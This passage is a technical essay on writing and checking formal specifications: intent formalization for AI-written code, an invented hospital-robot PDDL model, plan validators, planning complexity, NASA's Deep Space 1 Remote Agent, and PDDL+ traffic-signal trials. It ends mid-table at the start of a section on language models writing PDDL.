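Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code is now stating what a program should do and checking that the statement is right. Intent formalization is his term for translating informal requests into checkable specifications. His simplest example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A model will pick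 one, and a proof checker cannot detect whether the user meant the other.

Expert review does not reliably solve this. Lahiri describes a specification written by GPT-4 for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and forbids repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but it accepts an empty result for any input because it never requires the result to include the common elements.

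An automatic test exposed the gap by checking specifications against examples with known answers, without needing a program. For the lists [1, 2] and [2, 3], for example, the correct result is [2]. A sound specification must accept that result, and a complete one must reject altered versions of it, such as an empty list. But someone who knows what the user wants has to supply the examples, and the altered versions have to resemble mistakes that programs actually make.

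Another approach is to ask the user about the cases that matter most. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped build, generates several candidate programs and searches for inputs for which their results differ. It shows the user one such input with a possible result, which the user marks as right or wrong. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent. The study used small benchmark problems, and finding such inputs takes much more computation for large programs.

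The other cases partly support Lahiri's claim. The models did well when developers or an existing text had already settled what to prove. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can break a whole project's goal down into the right specification for each function. Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, forgot parts of the 50-line invariant his program needed, and found out only after the agent had spent a long time trying to prove it.

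The loop does help with specifications that require too much. Atmosphere's developers had written a lemma that the rest of a sequence never contains its first element. Sonnet 4.5 failed to prove it, then identified the sequence 1, 1 as a counterexample. It proposed corrections to five lemmas in the same file, and the developers confirmed all five. A specification that requires too little is easier to prove than the right one, so no failed proof reveals the mistake. The empty list of common elements went undetected for this reason, as did the FrodoKEM and SSH mistakes.

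Some proofs are still hard, as the failures with inductive invariants show. In Spiwack's project, the proof also used far more computing than the code did. But a wrong invariant inside a proof is harmless, like any other wrong step, because the checker rejects it and the agent can try another. Lahiri's claim is therefore more convincing about human attention than about total resources.

He also writes that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct, which is too strong a claim for software that follows a published standard. Philipp did not need to ask a user about FrodoKEM or SSH, because official test vectors and an independent implementation revealed the mistakes. A new device or service may have no such reference to check against. For example, no test vector gives the right delay for the infusion pump's pause alert.

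## A hospital delivery robot in PDDL: what has to be written down

An encryption library's specification describes data inside a computer. A robot that brings medicine to hospital patients acts on packs, rooms and people, so somebody has to describe those too before a planner can find a plan. According to Chrpa and Vallati's *Knowledge Engineering in Planning* (2017), researchers introduced PDDL for the 1998 International Planning Competition and derived it from STRIPS, an older and simpler planning language.

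The model below is a constructed example, not one that any hospital uses. It follows the grammar in Gerevini and Long's *BNF Description of PDDL3.0* (2005).

### The domain and a problem

```
(define (domain hospital-delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types robot room pack patient)
  (:predicates
    (robot-at ?r - robot ?x - room)
    (pack-at ?k - pack ?x - room)
    (carrying ?r - robot ?k - pack)
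    (delivered ?k - pack ?p - patient)
    (linked ?x - room ?y - room)
    (prescribed ?k - pack ?p - patient)
    (lies-in ?p - patient ?x - room))

  (:action move
    :parameters (?r - robot ?x - room ?y - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?x) (linked ?x ?y))
    :effect (and (not (robot-at ?r ?x)) (robot-at ?r ?y)))

  (:action pick
    :parameters (?r - robot ?k - pack ?x - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?x) (pack-at ?k ?x))
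    :effect (and (not (pack-at ?k ?x)) (carrying ?r ?k)))

  (:action deliver
    :parameters (?r - robot ?k - pack ?p - patient ?x - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?x) (carrying ?r ?k)
                       (prescribed ?k ?p) (lies-in ?p ?x))
    :effect (and (not (carrying ?r ?k)) (delivered ?k ?p))))
```

The requirements line lists the language features a planner must support to read the file, which here are basic actions and types. The next line introduces four types of object. Corridors count as rooms, which keeps the model short.

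Predicates are statements that can be true or false of particular objects. A name that starts with a question mark is a variable, so `?r - robot` stands for any robot. The first four predicates can change during a plan and describe where each robot and pack is, which robot carries which pack, and which packs have reached their patients. No action changes the last three, which record the connections between rooms, the prescriptions and the patients' rooms.

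A robot can move from room x to room y if it is in x and the two rooms connect. Afterwards it is in y and no longer in x. If the modeller forgot the `not` effect that removes the robot from x, the robot would remain in every room it had visited as far as the model is concerned, and a planner could produce a plan in which it delivers a pack to a room it has already left.

A robot can pick up a pack if both are in the same room. To deliver the pack, the robot must be carrying it and be in the room of the patient a doctor prescribed it for. This precondition prevents deliveries to the wrong patient if the prescriptions and room numbers in the file are correct.

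The domain contains no particular robot or patient. Those belong in the problem:

```
(define (problem one-pack)
  (:domain hospital-delivery)
  (:objects robot1 - robot
            pharmacy room1 - room
            pack1 - pack
            ada - patient)
  (:init (robot-at robot1 pharmacy)
         (pack-at pack1 pharmacy)
         (linked pharmacy room1) (linked room1 pharmacy)
         (prescribed pack1 ada)
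         (lies-in ada room1))
  (:goal (delivered pack1 ada)))
```

The file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. The planner treats any fact missing from the `:init` list as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. This keeps the list short, because nobody has to state that the pack is not in room 1.

### Checking a plan

A planner would return three actions: pick up the pack, move to room 1, and deliver the pack. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe a program that checks such plans. They built it for the third planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans.

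VAL starts from the initial facts. For each action, it checks that the preconditions hold in the current state, then removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those it makes true. After the last action, it checks that the goal holds.

| Action | What must be true before it | What has changed after it |
|---|---|---|
| pick robot1 pack1 pharmacy | Robot and pack are both in the pharmacy | The robot carries the pack, which is no longer in the pharmacy |
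| move robot1 pharmacy room1 | The robot is in the pharmacy, which connects to room 1 | The robot is in room 1 |
| deliver robot1 pack1 ada room1 | The robot is in room 1 with the pack, which is Ada's, and Ada lies there | Ada has the pack |

Swapping the first two actions would make the check fail at the second step, because the robot would have left the pharmacy without the pack. VAL also suggests repairs for a faulty plan. Howey and colleagues used this feature in a space operations project where people wrote the plans themselves and wanted to know whether they would work.

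Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found errors in VAL's implementation of this simple-looking procedure. VAL accepted some invalid plans. It could confuse two facts whose object names form the same string when joined, such as (P OA OB) and (P O AOB). It also rejected some valid plans and crashed on others. The faulty acceptances had not shown up in problems from past competitions.

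Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore defined a valid plan in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL. They then built a checker and proved that it accepts exactly the plans that meet the definition. It ran about as fast as VAL. The part that reads the PDDL files has not been proved correct, so it has to be trusted. The checker also covers only basic PDDL, because researchers do not agree on the exact meaning of some later features, such as actions that take time.

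### Three million actions and 10¹⁴⁵ states

Suppose the hospital has 3 robots, 50 rooms, 100 patients and 200 packs, and each pack is prescribed for one patient. Most planners begin by replacing the variables with objects, a step called grounding. The action *deliver* takes a robot, a pack, a patient and a room as parameters, so it has 3 × 200 × 100 × 50 = 3,000,000 instances.

Nearly all of them are impossible. Each pack belongs to one patient, and each patient lies in one room, so choosing a pack determines the patient and the room. That leaves 3 × 200 = 600 deliveries. A planner can work this out before searching, because no action changes the prescriptions or the patients' rooms. The number of other actions also falls if all the packs start in the pharmacy and the 50 rooms are joined by 49 two-way connections, the fewest possible.

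| Action | Instances with any objects | Instances that can happen |
|---|---|---|
| move | 7,500 | 294 |
| pick | 30,000 | 600 |
| deliver | 3,000,000 | 600 |

The model still has about 10¹⁴⁵ states, far too many to visit one by one. Each of the 200 packs is in the pharmacy, on one of three robots or with its patient, which gives 5²⁰⁰ combinations. Each robot can be in any of 50 rooms, which multiplies that number by 50³.

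A planner only needs one path to the goal, and here one is easy to find. A robot that starts in the pharmacy can pick up all 200 packs, travel through the whole building in at most 98 moves and hand out the packs on the way, so fewer than 500 actions are enough. A real robot could not carry 200 packs, but the model allows it because no load limit was written down. No action can make the goal unreachable, since every robot can always go back and every pack it picks up can still reach its patient.

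Many planners find such paths by estimating how far each state is from the goal. They count the actions needed to reach the goal in a simplified problem where actions never make anything false, so a robot that enters a new room also remains in the old one. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time when all preconditions and effects are positive. A planner can therefore compute the estimate quickly for each state it considers and continue from the states with the lowest estimates.

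In general, planning is much harder. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. Researchers expect that no fast method works for every planning problem, though nobody has proved this.

The memory stays small because the computer doesn't have to store the plan. To find out whether a plan of up to N steps leads from one state to another, it can try every possible halfway state and check each half the same way. Each level halves the length, so even a plan that passed through all 10¹⁴⁵ hospital states would need only about 480 levels. The search can still take very long, because every level goes through all the possible halfway states again.

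The hospital problem is easy because the deliveries hardly affect each other. Its actions are also simple, but that is not enough to make planning easy. Once a planner has grounded the actions and removed the fixed facts, each action has at most two positive preconditions and two effects, and planning is PSPACE-complete even under that restriction.

The Tower of Hanoi is the opposite case. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs it has about 3 × 10³⁰ states, far fewer than the hospital, but its shortest solution takes more than 18 billion billion moves because the player has to keep moving the small discs out of the way.

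Planning can also become harder if the hospital manager wants the plan with the fewest steps, because the planner then has to compare plans instead of accepting the first one it finds. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan of at most k steps exists is NP-complete even when every action has one positive precondition and one positive effect, so the problem probably has no fast general method.

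### Safety rules for the whole plan

A precondition must hold just before an action, but some hospital rules apply to the whole plan, such as a rule that two robots must never share a narrow corridor. PDDL3 has constraints for such rules. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes how modellers can put them in the domain as safety conditions or operating procedures that every valid plan must respect.

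To add the corridor rule and an identity check before each delivery, the modeller needs two new predicates, *narrow* for corridors and *checked* for patients, and a new action:

```
(:action check-identity
  :parameters (?r - robot ?p - patient ?x - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?x) (lies-in ?p ?x))
  :effect (checked ?p))
```

The domain can then contain both rules:

```
(:constraints (and
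  (forall (?a ?b - robot ?x - room)
    (always (imply (and (narrow ?x) (robot-at ?a ?x) (robot-at ?b ?x))
                   (= ?a ?b))))
  (forall (?k - pack ?p - patient)
    (sometime-before (delivered ?k ?p) (checked ?p)))))
```

The `always` rule requires that each narrow corridor contain at most one robot in every state of the plan. The `sometime-before` rule allows a pack to reach a patient only if that patient's check was complete in an earlier state. The original three-step plan now fails, because a valid plan needs a fourth action, the check, before the delivery. VAL has been able to check such constraints for about twenty years, according to the release list on King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

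The identity rule is easy to get wrong because, as the reference site Planning.wiki explains, the condition that comes later in time goes first in the formula. If the modeller reverses the two, the rule requires a delivery before every check. A plan with no checks would satisfy it, so the original three-step plan would pass again.

Even with the steps in the right order, the rule is weaker than it looks. No action makes *checked* false, so one check in the morning covers every later delivery to that patient in the plan. The check also can't fail, because its precondition, that Ada is in room 1, is given as a fact in the model. The model has no state in which the robot scans a wristband and finds someone else in the bed.

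PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called preferences. A plan that violates one is still valid but gets a worse score, based on a weight the modeller chooses. Preferences are useful for wishes such as finishing early. If the modeller wrote the identity check as a preference, a planner could skip it whenever the time saved outweighed the penalty.

Some modellers put safety rules into the preconditions instead of writing them as constraints. They would let a robot move into the corridor only if it is empty. A planner then finds safe plans more easily, but the model treats collisions as impossible, even though a real robot can drive into an occupied corridor.

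Chrpa and Vallati describe this habit among experts in a 2016 modelling competition. The teams had to model a hero who dies if he enters a monster's room without a sword. They wrote actions that did not let him enter without one, so no plan could kill him, but the models no longer fully matched the specification. Chrpa and Vallati warn that people outside the field may find such models hard to understand, and they recommend keeping the description of the world separate from advice to the planner. Separation also helps with a safety case, because an engineer can list the safety rules and show them to the hospital without first extracting them from the actions.

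### A valid plan that harms the patient

Suppose that pack 1 contains penicillin and Ada is allergic to it. The robot picks up the pack, drives to room 1, checks Ada's identity and delivers it. Every precondition holds, and the plan respects both safety rules and reaches the goal. VAL would accept the plan, and so would a checker that had been proved correct.

The model contains no drugs or allergies, so no rule in it can forbid this plan. A modeller who thinks of the problem can add a type for drugs, predicates for what a pack contains and what a patient is allergic to, and another constraint:

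```
(forall (?k - pack ?p - patient ?d - drug)
  (always (not (and (delivered ?k ?p) (contains ?k ?d)
                    (allergic ?p ?d)))))
```

With the right facts in the problem file, no plan can now bring Ada the penicillin. But under the closed-world assumption, the planner treats any unrecorded allergy as absent, so the rule would let a robot bring penicillin to a patient who arrived unconscious an hour ago and could not report any allergies.

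A safer model reverses the condition and allows delivery only if the predicate *cleared* is true, which it is only after a pharmacist has approved this pack for this patient. If the entry is missing, the robot can't deliver. Both versions pass every syntax check and may produce the same plans on test data without gaps, so someone who understands both PDDL and hospital records has to notice the difference.

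The pharmacist's approval also keeps the model small. Without it, the modeller would have to represent drug interactions, maximum doses, kidney function and meals, each with its own predicates and data. The model instead relies on the pharmacist to consider all of these, so the plan's safety depends on the pharmacist's judgement.

### What basic PDDL assumes

Other omissions come from the language itself. Basic PDDL makes assumptions that suit a puzzle better than a hospital, though researchers have developed extensions that relax most of them.

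| Assumption | What it means in the hospital | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| The problem lists every object | A patient who arrives at noon does not exist | None of those below; someone has to update the file and plan again |
| Every fact is known | A missing allergy record means no allergy | RDDL, a separate language that can describe partial knowledge |
| Every action has its stated effects | The robot never drops a pack | PPDDL, in which effects have probabilities |
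| Only the plan's actions change the world | Nurses never move a bed or block a corridor | PDDL+, with processes and events; MA-PDDL, with several planning agents |
| Actions take no time, and there are no quantities | Robots jump between rooms and never run out of charge | PDDL2.1, with durations and numbers |

Fox and Long, in *PDDL2.1*, added time and numbers because researchers wanted to apply planners to realistic problems, including observation schedules and planetary rovers for space research. In their extension, a move that takes 40 seconds looks like this:

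```
(:durative-action move
  :parameters (?r - robot ?x - room ?y - room)
  :duration (= ?duration 40)
  :condition (at start (and (robot-at ?r ?x) (linked ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (robot-at ?r ?x)))
               (at end (robot-at ?r ?y))))
```

This version is more realistic, but it lets two robots meet in a doorway without breaking the corridor rule. A robot leaves the old room at the start of a move and reaches the new one at the end, so for 40 seconds the model records no location for it. Another robot can therefore enter the narrow corridor while the first is still on its way out. The modeller can prevent this by adding the new room at the start of the move and removing the old one only at the end, so that the robot occupies both rooms during the move.

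PDDL+ describes changes that happen without any action, such as a battery draining. Continuous change also makes plans harder to check. In an example from Howey and colleagues, the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 must hold for all times t between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, but about −0.44 at t = 0.5. If this expression were the robot's charge above a safe minimum, a checker that tested only the start and end of the action would miss that the charge had fallen below the minimum in between. VAL therefore has to find where such expressions cross zero, and Howey and colleagues restricted the equations a modeller may write so that it can.

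When a robot's actions can fail at random, a planner can give the hospital a probability of success instead of a guarantee. If a robot drops one pack in a thousand, and drops are independent, the chance of at least one drop in 200 deliveries is 18 percent. A fixed list of actions is not enough, because the plan must also cover what the robot does after a drop. The hospital could trust the calculated probability only if somebody had measured how often the robots drop things.

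### The price of a richer language

Basic planning is hard, but a computer can in principle always determine whether a plan exists, because the number of states is finite. This is no longer true once a model contains unbounded numbers. Malte Helmert showed in 2002 that numeric planning is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine whether a plan exists for every problem, even with unlimited time. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) recounts the argument.

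Helmert's proof needs only two numeric variables, actions that add fixed amounts to them, comparisons with zero, and true-or-false facts. With these, a planning problem can imitate a simple computer with two counters, which can run any program, though slowly. A planner that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible.

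A later result by Gnad and colleagues reduced the requirement to two numbers and a single true-or-false fact. Helal and Lakemeyer then proved that with only two numbers, a program can always find the answer. This boundary is very close to the simplest numeric models, so a useful hospital model with battery charges and distances would lie well beyond it.

An engineer can avoid undecidability by limiting each number to a finite set of values, which keeps the number of states finite. A battery charge in whole percent has 101 possible values, so three robots' batteries multiply the hospital's 10¹⁴⁵ states by about a million, to about 10¹⁵¹. Undecidability also affects only the search for a plan. If a plan has simple numeric effects, a checker can verify it by doing the arithmetic step by step.

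Planner support is a more immediate limit. Chrpa and Vallati wrote in 2017 that no planner supported all of PDDL, or even all of the 1998 version. Dozens of planners could handle basic actions with types. Several could handle durations, but few of those also handled numbers or fully supported actions that overlap in time. They quoted an anonymous reviewer who called it "almost a law in PDDL planning" that each extra feature sharply reduces both the number of planners that can read a model and their efficiency.

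Chrpa and Vallati therefore advise modellers to use as few features as possible. This is sensible for anyone who needs a plan, but the choice of planner can then influence which parts of the hospital appear in the model. If the best available planner does not support constraints, the modeller has to write the corridor rule as a precondition, or the hospital has to check it after planning.

*The Power of Modeling* (2011), a commentary by the developer of the planner TLPlan, argues that some of the new features in PDDL2.1 were unnecessary. TLPlan took part in the 2002 competition, and its developer found that more careful modelling could easily reproduce many of the features used there. The hospital example partly supports this view, since making *checked* a precondition of *deliver* would enforce the same order as the `sometime-before` rule. But the argument depends on having a skilled modeller,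 and the competition models of the sword-carrying hero show that even skilled modellers do not always stay close to the specification.

### How much work modelling takes

Few measurements of this work have been published. In *MyPDDL*, Strobel and Kirsch (2020) call writing PDDL complex, error-prone and cumbersome, and note that when a planner finds a poor plan or none, the reason is often a fault in the model. They tested a PDDL editor with eight people who had programmed before but had never used PDDL. After a 30-minute video tutorial, each participant had six minutes to find 17 planted errors in a 54-line domain.

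On average, participants found 7.6 errors in a plain editor and 10.3 in one that coloured syntactically correct code. Only two people found all 17 errors, both with the colours. The participants were beginners under time pressure, so the results are weak evidence about professionals. The colours reveal only faults in the notation, such as a missing bracket or a misspelt keyword, so they would not show that an allergy rule was missing.

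Chrpa and Vallati mention a comparison of three ways to build models, for road accidents, the calibration of machine tools and urban traffic control. In one, an expert used a plain text editor, and the other two used specialised tools. Every approach needed specific expertise, the tools did not support teamwork, and good methods for finding errors were lacking. In the 2016 competition, teams of up to four people had to model short scenarios within a fixed time, and most used no specialised tools. Their models of the same scenario varied so much that planners performed very differently on them, even on tiny problems.

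None of these studies gives the number of hours needed to model a working hospital, factory or warehouse. The seL4 project reported the person-years spent on each part of its proof, but planning has no comparable record, so any general estimate of the effort needed to build a PDDL model would be a guess. It would also be hard to tell when a model is finished because, as Chrpa and Vallati point out, the field has no agreed measure of model quality.

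An experienced modeller could quickly type the domain, which takes about 25 lines. It would take longer to find out from nurses and pharmacists that robots block each other in the corridor, that patients change rooms and that an empty allergy field can mean two different things. The problem file for the full hospital needs 601 facts: 200 pack locations, 200 prescriptions, 100 patient room assignments, 98 connections between rooms and 3 robot positions. A hospital database could supply most of them, but many change from one round to the next, and any wrong entry can lead to a wrong delivery even when the plan is valid.

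The distances between rooms add more to write down. PDDL has no square root, so a modeller who wants straight-line distances must calculate them from the rooms' coordinates elsewhere and copy them in. Strobel and Kirsch's editor does this automatically, but it writes one line for every ordered pair of places, including each place with itself, so 50 rooms produce 2,500 lines. Language models might do some of the writing, but Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

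## Planning in operation: the Deep Space 1 spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA let a planner run a spacecraft, Deep Space 1. The spacecraft had launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including the Remote Agent, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Operators normally control a spacecraft by sending it long lists of commands with exact times. They instead gave the Remote Agent goals such as spending an hour a day on navigation and running the engine for at most 12 hours. The program had to work out the commands itself and change its plan if equipment failed.

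### Planner, executive and diagnoser

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the development team's own report, describes three main components. One of these, the planner, turned goals into a schedule. The spacecraft had to photograph asteroids to find out where it was, so the planner requested a list of them from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added the turns that would point the camera. A plan had only 15 to 25 activities to carry out but took 50 to 90 minutes to compute, so the planner could not deal with anything urgent.

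The Smart Executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity into commands and kept checking that the activity's conditions still held, which is known as execution monitoring. If the camera turned off during an activity that needed it, the Executive tried to switch it back on.

Livingstone, the diagnoser, worked out what state the equipment was in. The sensors did not measure everything, so it relied on a model that listed each component's normal and failure modes. A switch, for example, could be on, off or stuck on. After every command, Livingstone predicted what the sensors should show. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that explained them. If current still flowed after a command to switch off, the switch might be stuck or the current sensor might be wrong.

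If a fault had a simple remedy, such as repeating a command or resetting a device, the Executive applied it and continued with the plan. If every remedy failed, it discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby mode and requested a new plan that accounted for the fault (replanning).

### What the engineers wrote down

The planner's modelling language was not PDDL. Work on the Remote Agent began in 1995, three years before PDDL appeared, and its planner used a language called DDL (Domain Description Language). In basic PDDL, an action changes facts from one moment to the next. In DDL, actions and states both occupy stretches of time on parallel timelines, and rules say how these stretches must fit together. In simplified notation, the rule for the ion engine is:

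```
thrusting (heading)
    power:         2,416 watts
    throughout:    spacecraft points at (heading)
    just before:   engine in standby
    just after:    engine in standby
```

The planner could therefore schedule thrusting only if the spacecraft pointed the right way throughout. Like PDDL, DDL required engineers to write down every state, action and timing rule that the planner would need. The camera had 14 such rules and the propulsion system had 12.

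Livingstone's model covered 57 components of 12 kinds. The engineers described them only in broad terms, giving the direction of a thruster's push but not its force. Most components had an "unknown" mode that was compatible with any sensor reading, so Livingstone could conclude that something had failed even if nobody had foreseen how. The power buses had no failure mode, because the engineers considered such a failure too unlikely, and too deadly, to be worth diagnosing.

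The models left out much of the spacecraft. They covered the camera, the engine, attitude control and parts of the power and data systems. Conventional software ran the rest, and either that software or an operator on the ground could shut down the Remote Agent with a single command.

### Two years of problem reports

The whole development cost $8 million. Between April 1997 and April 1999, the team filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner. About 45 percent of those concerned the planner's model, and fewer than 10 percent concerned its search engine. The number of bugs was higher than the number of reports because developers fixed many without filing one, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999).

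Bernard and colleagues concluded that abstract models of this kind need little tuning. The models for the Executive and Livingstone stayed the same for a year and a half. The planner's model changed in that period, but only to speed up the search, not to add new knowledge about the spacecraft. Roughly a hundred reports about one model is still a lot of tuning, and the reason for the changes matters less to whoever pays for the work.

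The hardest problems came from interactions. In one case, whether the planner found a plan in time depended on a combination of three durations: starting the engine, waiting for the next chance to take pictures, and turning to the first asteroid. The team's test generator covered every pair of values but not every set of three, so it missed the problem. The testers had also assumed that a turn takes at most 20 minutes, when some took more than an hour.

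In March 1999, the mission's managers limited engine use to about 12 hours and ruled out switching off the camera. The team compressed a six-day scenario into two days. This removed the slack between activities, and the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. A fault could require a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days. The team identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would still fail for about 0.5 percent of starting times.

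By then, correcting the model had become risky too. Any change could invalidate earlier tests, and the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to the software, including 6 of the last 10. In some cases, the team left a known fault in the model and made a rule to avoid the situation that would trigger it.

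### Checking the lock table with SPIN

All this testing concentrated on the models, but the programs that used the models could also contain errors. In April and May 1997, a group at NASA Ames looked for errors in the Executive using SPIN, a model checker for programs whose parts run at the same time. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes this work.

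The Executive ran many tasks at once, and one might need the camera on while another needed it off. A task therefore had to lock a property such as "camera on" in a shared table before relying on it. A background routine called the daemon compared the table with the spacecraft's state and interrupted any task whose locked property no longer held.

SPIN could not read Lisp, the language of the Executive. The group translated about 3,000 lines by hand into a 500-line model, leaving out whatever did not affect the lock table and allowing only a few tasks. This took 12 person-weeks. The checking took about a week, and the computer typically needed no more than 20 seconds to explore up to 200,000 states. The group checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that

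always (property broken → eventually (tasks informed)).

The group found five errors, all of them in the Lisp program as well as the model. One violated the rule about locks, three violated the formula, and the fifth only made some code run twice. But the group hadn't proved that their simplified model kept all the program's errors, so they may have missed others.

One of the errors involved a gap between two steps of the daemon:

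1. The daemon finds that the table matches the spacecraft. It then checks a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so it decides to sleep until the next signal.
2. Before it falls asleep, a property breaks and a signal goes out. The daemon is not waiting yet, so the signal has no effect.
3. The daemon goes to sleep and misses the broken property.

The group recommended putting the check and the wait into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

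### A deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control on May 17, 1999. The team became worried when its planner searched in a different order than it had on the ground. The onboard list of asteroids differed from the one used in the rehearsal, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. Later, the team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. After repeated attempts to turn the camera off failed, the Executive requested a new plan, and the planner produced one that left the camera on.

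By 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team could see that the Remote Agent had not stopped the engine as planned. The Executive was stuck, although the spacecraft was in no danger. Operators used low-level commands to gather information and then ended the experiment, and by late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two tasks in the Executive were in a deadlock, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had checked its counter and then missed a signal just before going to sleep, so it never sent the signal the other needed. The daemon had the same mistake in a different part of the Executive.

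Replanning could not help here because the Executive was the component that had to detect a failed plan and request a new one. People on the ground had to detect the failure instead.

The team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it. The correction had not been tested enough, and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur, since thousands of runs on the ground had never triggered it. On Friday, the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario and met the remaining 30 percent of its objectives.

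Even in this run, a message about the engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong from then on. The error turned out to be harmless. Resending the sensor values at regular intervals would have prevented it, but the team had considered that beyond the scope of the experiment.

### What the 1997 study had covered

The SPIN study could not have caught the deadlock, because nobody had written the faulty code when the study ended. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, and the Remote Agent relied on conventional testing for approval to fly.

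On the Friday after the deadlock, the group at Ames got the Executive's source code and began looking for the fault. They had heard only that it involved communication between a planner process and an Executive process. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a small model of them in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool the group had developed after the 1997 study, translated the model for SPIN. By Sunday, SPIN had reported the deadlock.

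This is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that a routine check would have found the fault, because members of the group recognised the pattern from 1997 and knew what to look for. Havelund and colleagues claim only that extending the first study to the rest of the Executive might have revealed the error.

The group also simplified the weekend model by making its counter return to 0 after 2, because a counter that can grow forever gives a model infinitely many states. Three new signals therefore looked the same as none in the model, and the group had not proved that this was harmless. They later used an automatic tool to replace the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the task's count equals the current count", and a logic solver to keep those statements consistent with the original program.

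Verifying one part of a program does not guarantee that another part is correct, even when the code has the same structure. But an error found in one place is a good reason to look for it elsewhere. Once the group had described the gap between the check and the wait, a programmer could have searched new code for the same pattern without a model checker.

### Traffic signals in West Yorkshire

The Remote Agent controlled its spacecraft for less than a week in total. Planners that use PDDL+, the extension of PDDL with processes and events, have controlled traffic signals in trials in the Hull city region and in Kirklees, West Yorkshire, according to *A CASP-based Solution for Traffic Signal Optimisation*. Many cities already have systems that adjust signals to the traffic their sensors detect. These systems cannot prepare for a thousand cars that will leave a stadium in an hour, but a planner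 can if someone includes those cars in the problem. McCluskey and Vallati (2017), in *Embedding Automated Planning within Urban Traffic Management Operations*, describe a project in a large city centre that focused on such exceptional situations, including roadworks and road closures.

*PDDL+ Models for Deployable yet Effective Traffic Signal Optimisation* (El Kouaiti, Percassi and colleagues, 2024) models a 1.3-kilometre route with six junctions near Huddersfield. Each junction cycles through stages, and in each stage certain lights are green. A PDDL+ process moves vehicles at a fixed rate while their light is green, and an event starts the next stage.

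The modellers had to revise the planner's choices several times:

- In early models, the planner could end a stage at any time after its minimum length. There was no effective way to limit the length of the whole cycle, as the regulations require.
- A later version let the planner lengthen or shorten stages within such limits.
- Trials then showed that the control system in Kirklees accepts only timings uploaded at least a day in advance. The traffic engineers also wanted every cycle to have the same length, to keep neighbouring junctions in step.

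In the newest models, the planner therefore chooses only between preset timings. For a junction with three stages, these might be 20, 20 and 50 seconds or 20, 50 and 20 seconds, both of which add up to 90 seconds.

The last revision came from constraints imposed by the equipment and people that would have to carry out the plans, not from how traffic behaves. El Kouaiti and colleagues warn that such constraints can change drastically even within one area. The restrictions also reduced the planner's freedom. *Improved Models for Automated Planning-Based Urban Traffic Control* proposes a compromise that limits the length of cycles and the differences between consecutive ones. On data from West Yorkshire, this approach performed about as well as fully flexible models.

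The Kirklees models simplify how junctions work. In the models, every stage takes place and every pause between stages has a fixed length, estimated from past data, whereas a real junction can skip a stage when nobody is waiting, and its pauses vary. Engineers can test these simplifications by running the old system's timings through the model and comparing the simulated traffic with what the sensors recorded at the time.

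El Kouaiti and colleagues tested the new models on historical data and found the resulting plans comparable with those from the best existing methods. This supports the choice of preset timings, but historical data cannot show how drivers would respond to a new plan.

Other safeguards remain when traffic departs from the planner's model. The planner is an add-on that engineers activate when they need it. An operator sets its goals, or the engineers define them in advance for routine situations. The existing control system checks each plan, carries it out, and can still skip a stage that nobody needs. The stages also group the lights so that traffic can cross the junction safely. A wrong forecast for the stadium would therefore probably cause a longer queue rather than a collision.

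## Language models that write PDDL: how often the result is right

On Deep Space 1 and in Kirklees, engineers wrote the planner's model by hand and revised it many times. A language model can do some of this work by translating a description in ordinary English into PDDL, which a planner then uses to search for a plan as usual. If the PDDL describes the wrong task, even a planner that works correctly will solve that task instead of the intended one.

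Published success rates for language models that write PDDL range from about 25 to 96 percent. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each study counts as success and how much of the PDDL a person supplied in advance.

### Four tests for the same files

Suppose a language model has to write the hospital delivery model from a one-page English description. The table lists four increasingly strict tests, each with a fault that the earlier tests would not reveal.

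| Test | A fault that only this test or a stricter one reveals |
|---|---|
| The files parse | A bracket is missing |
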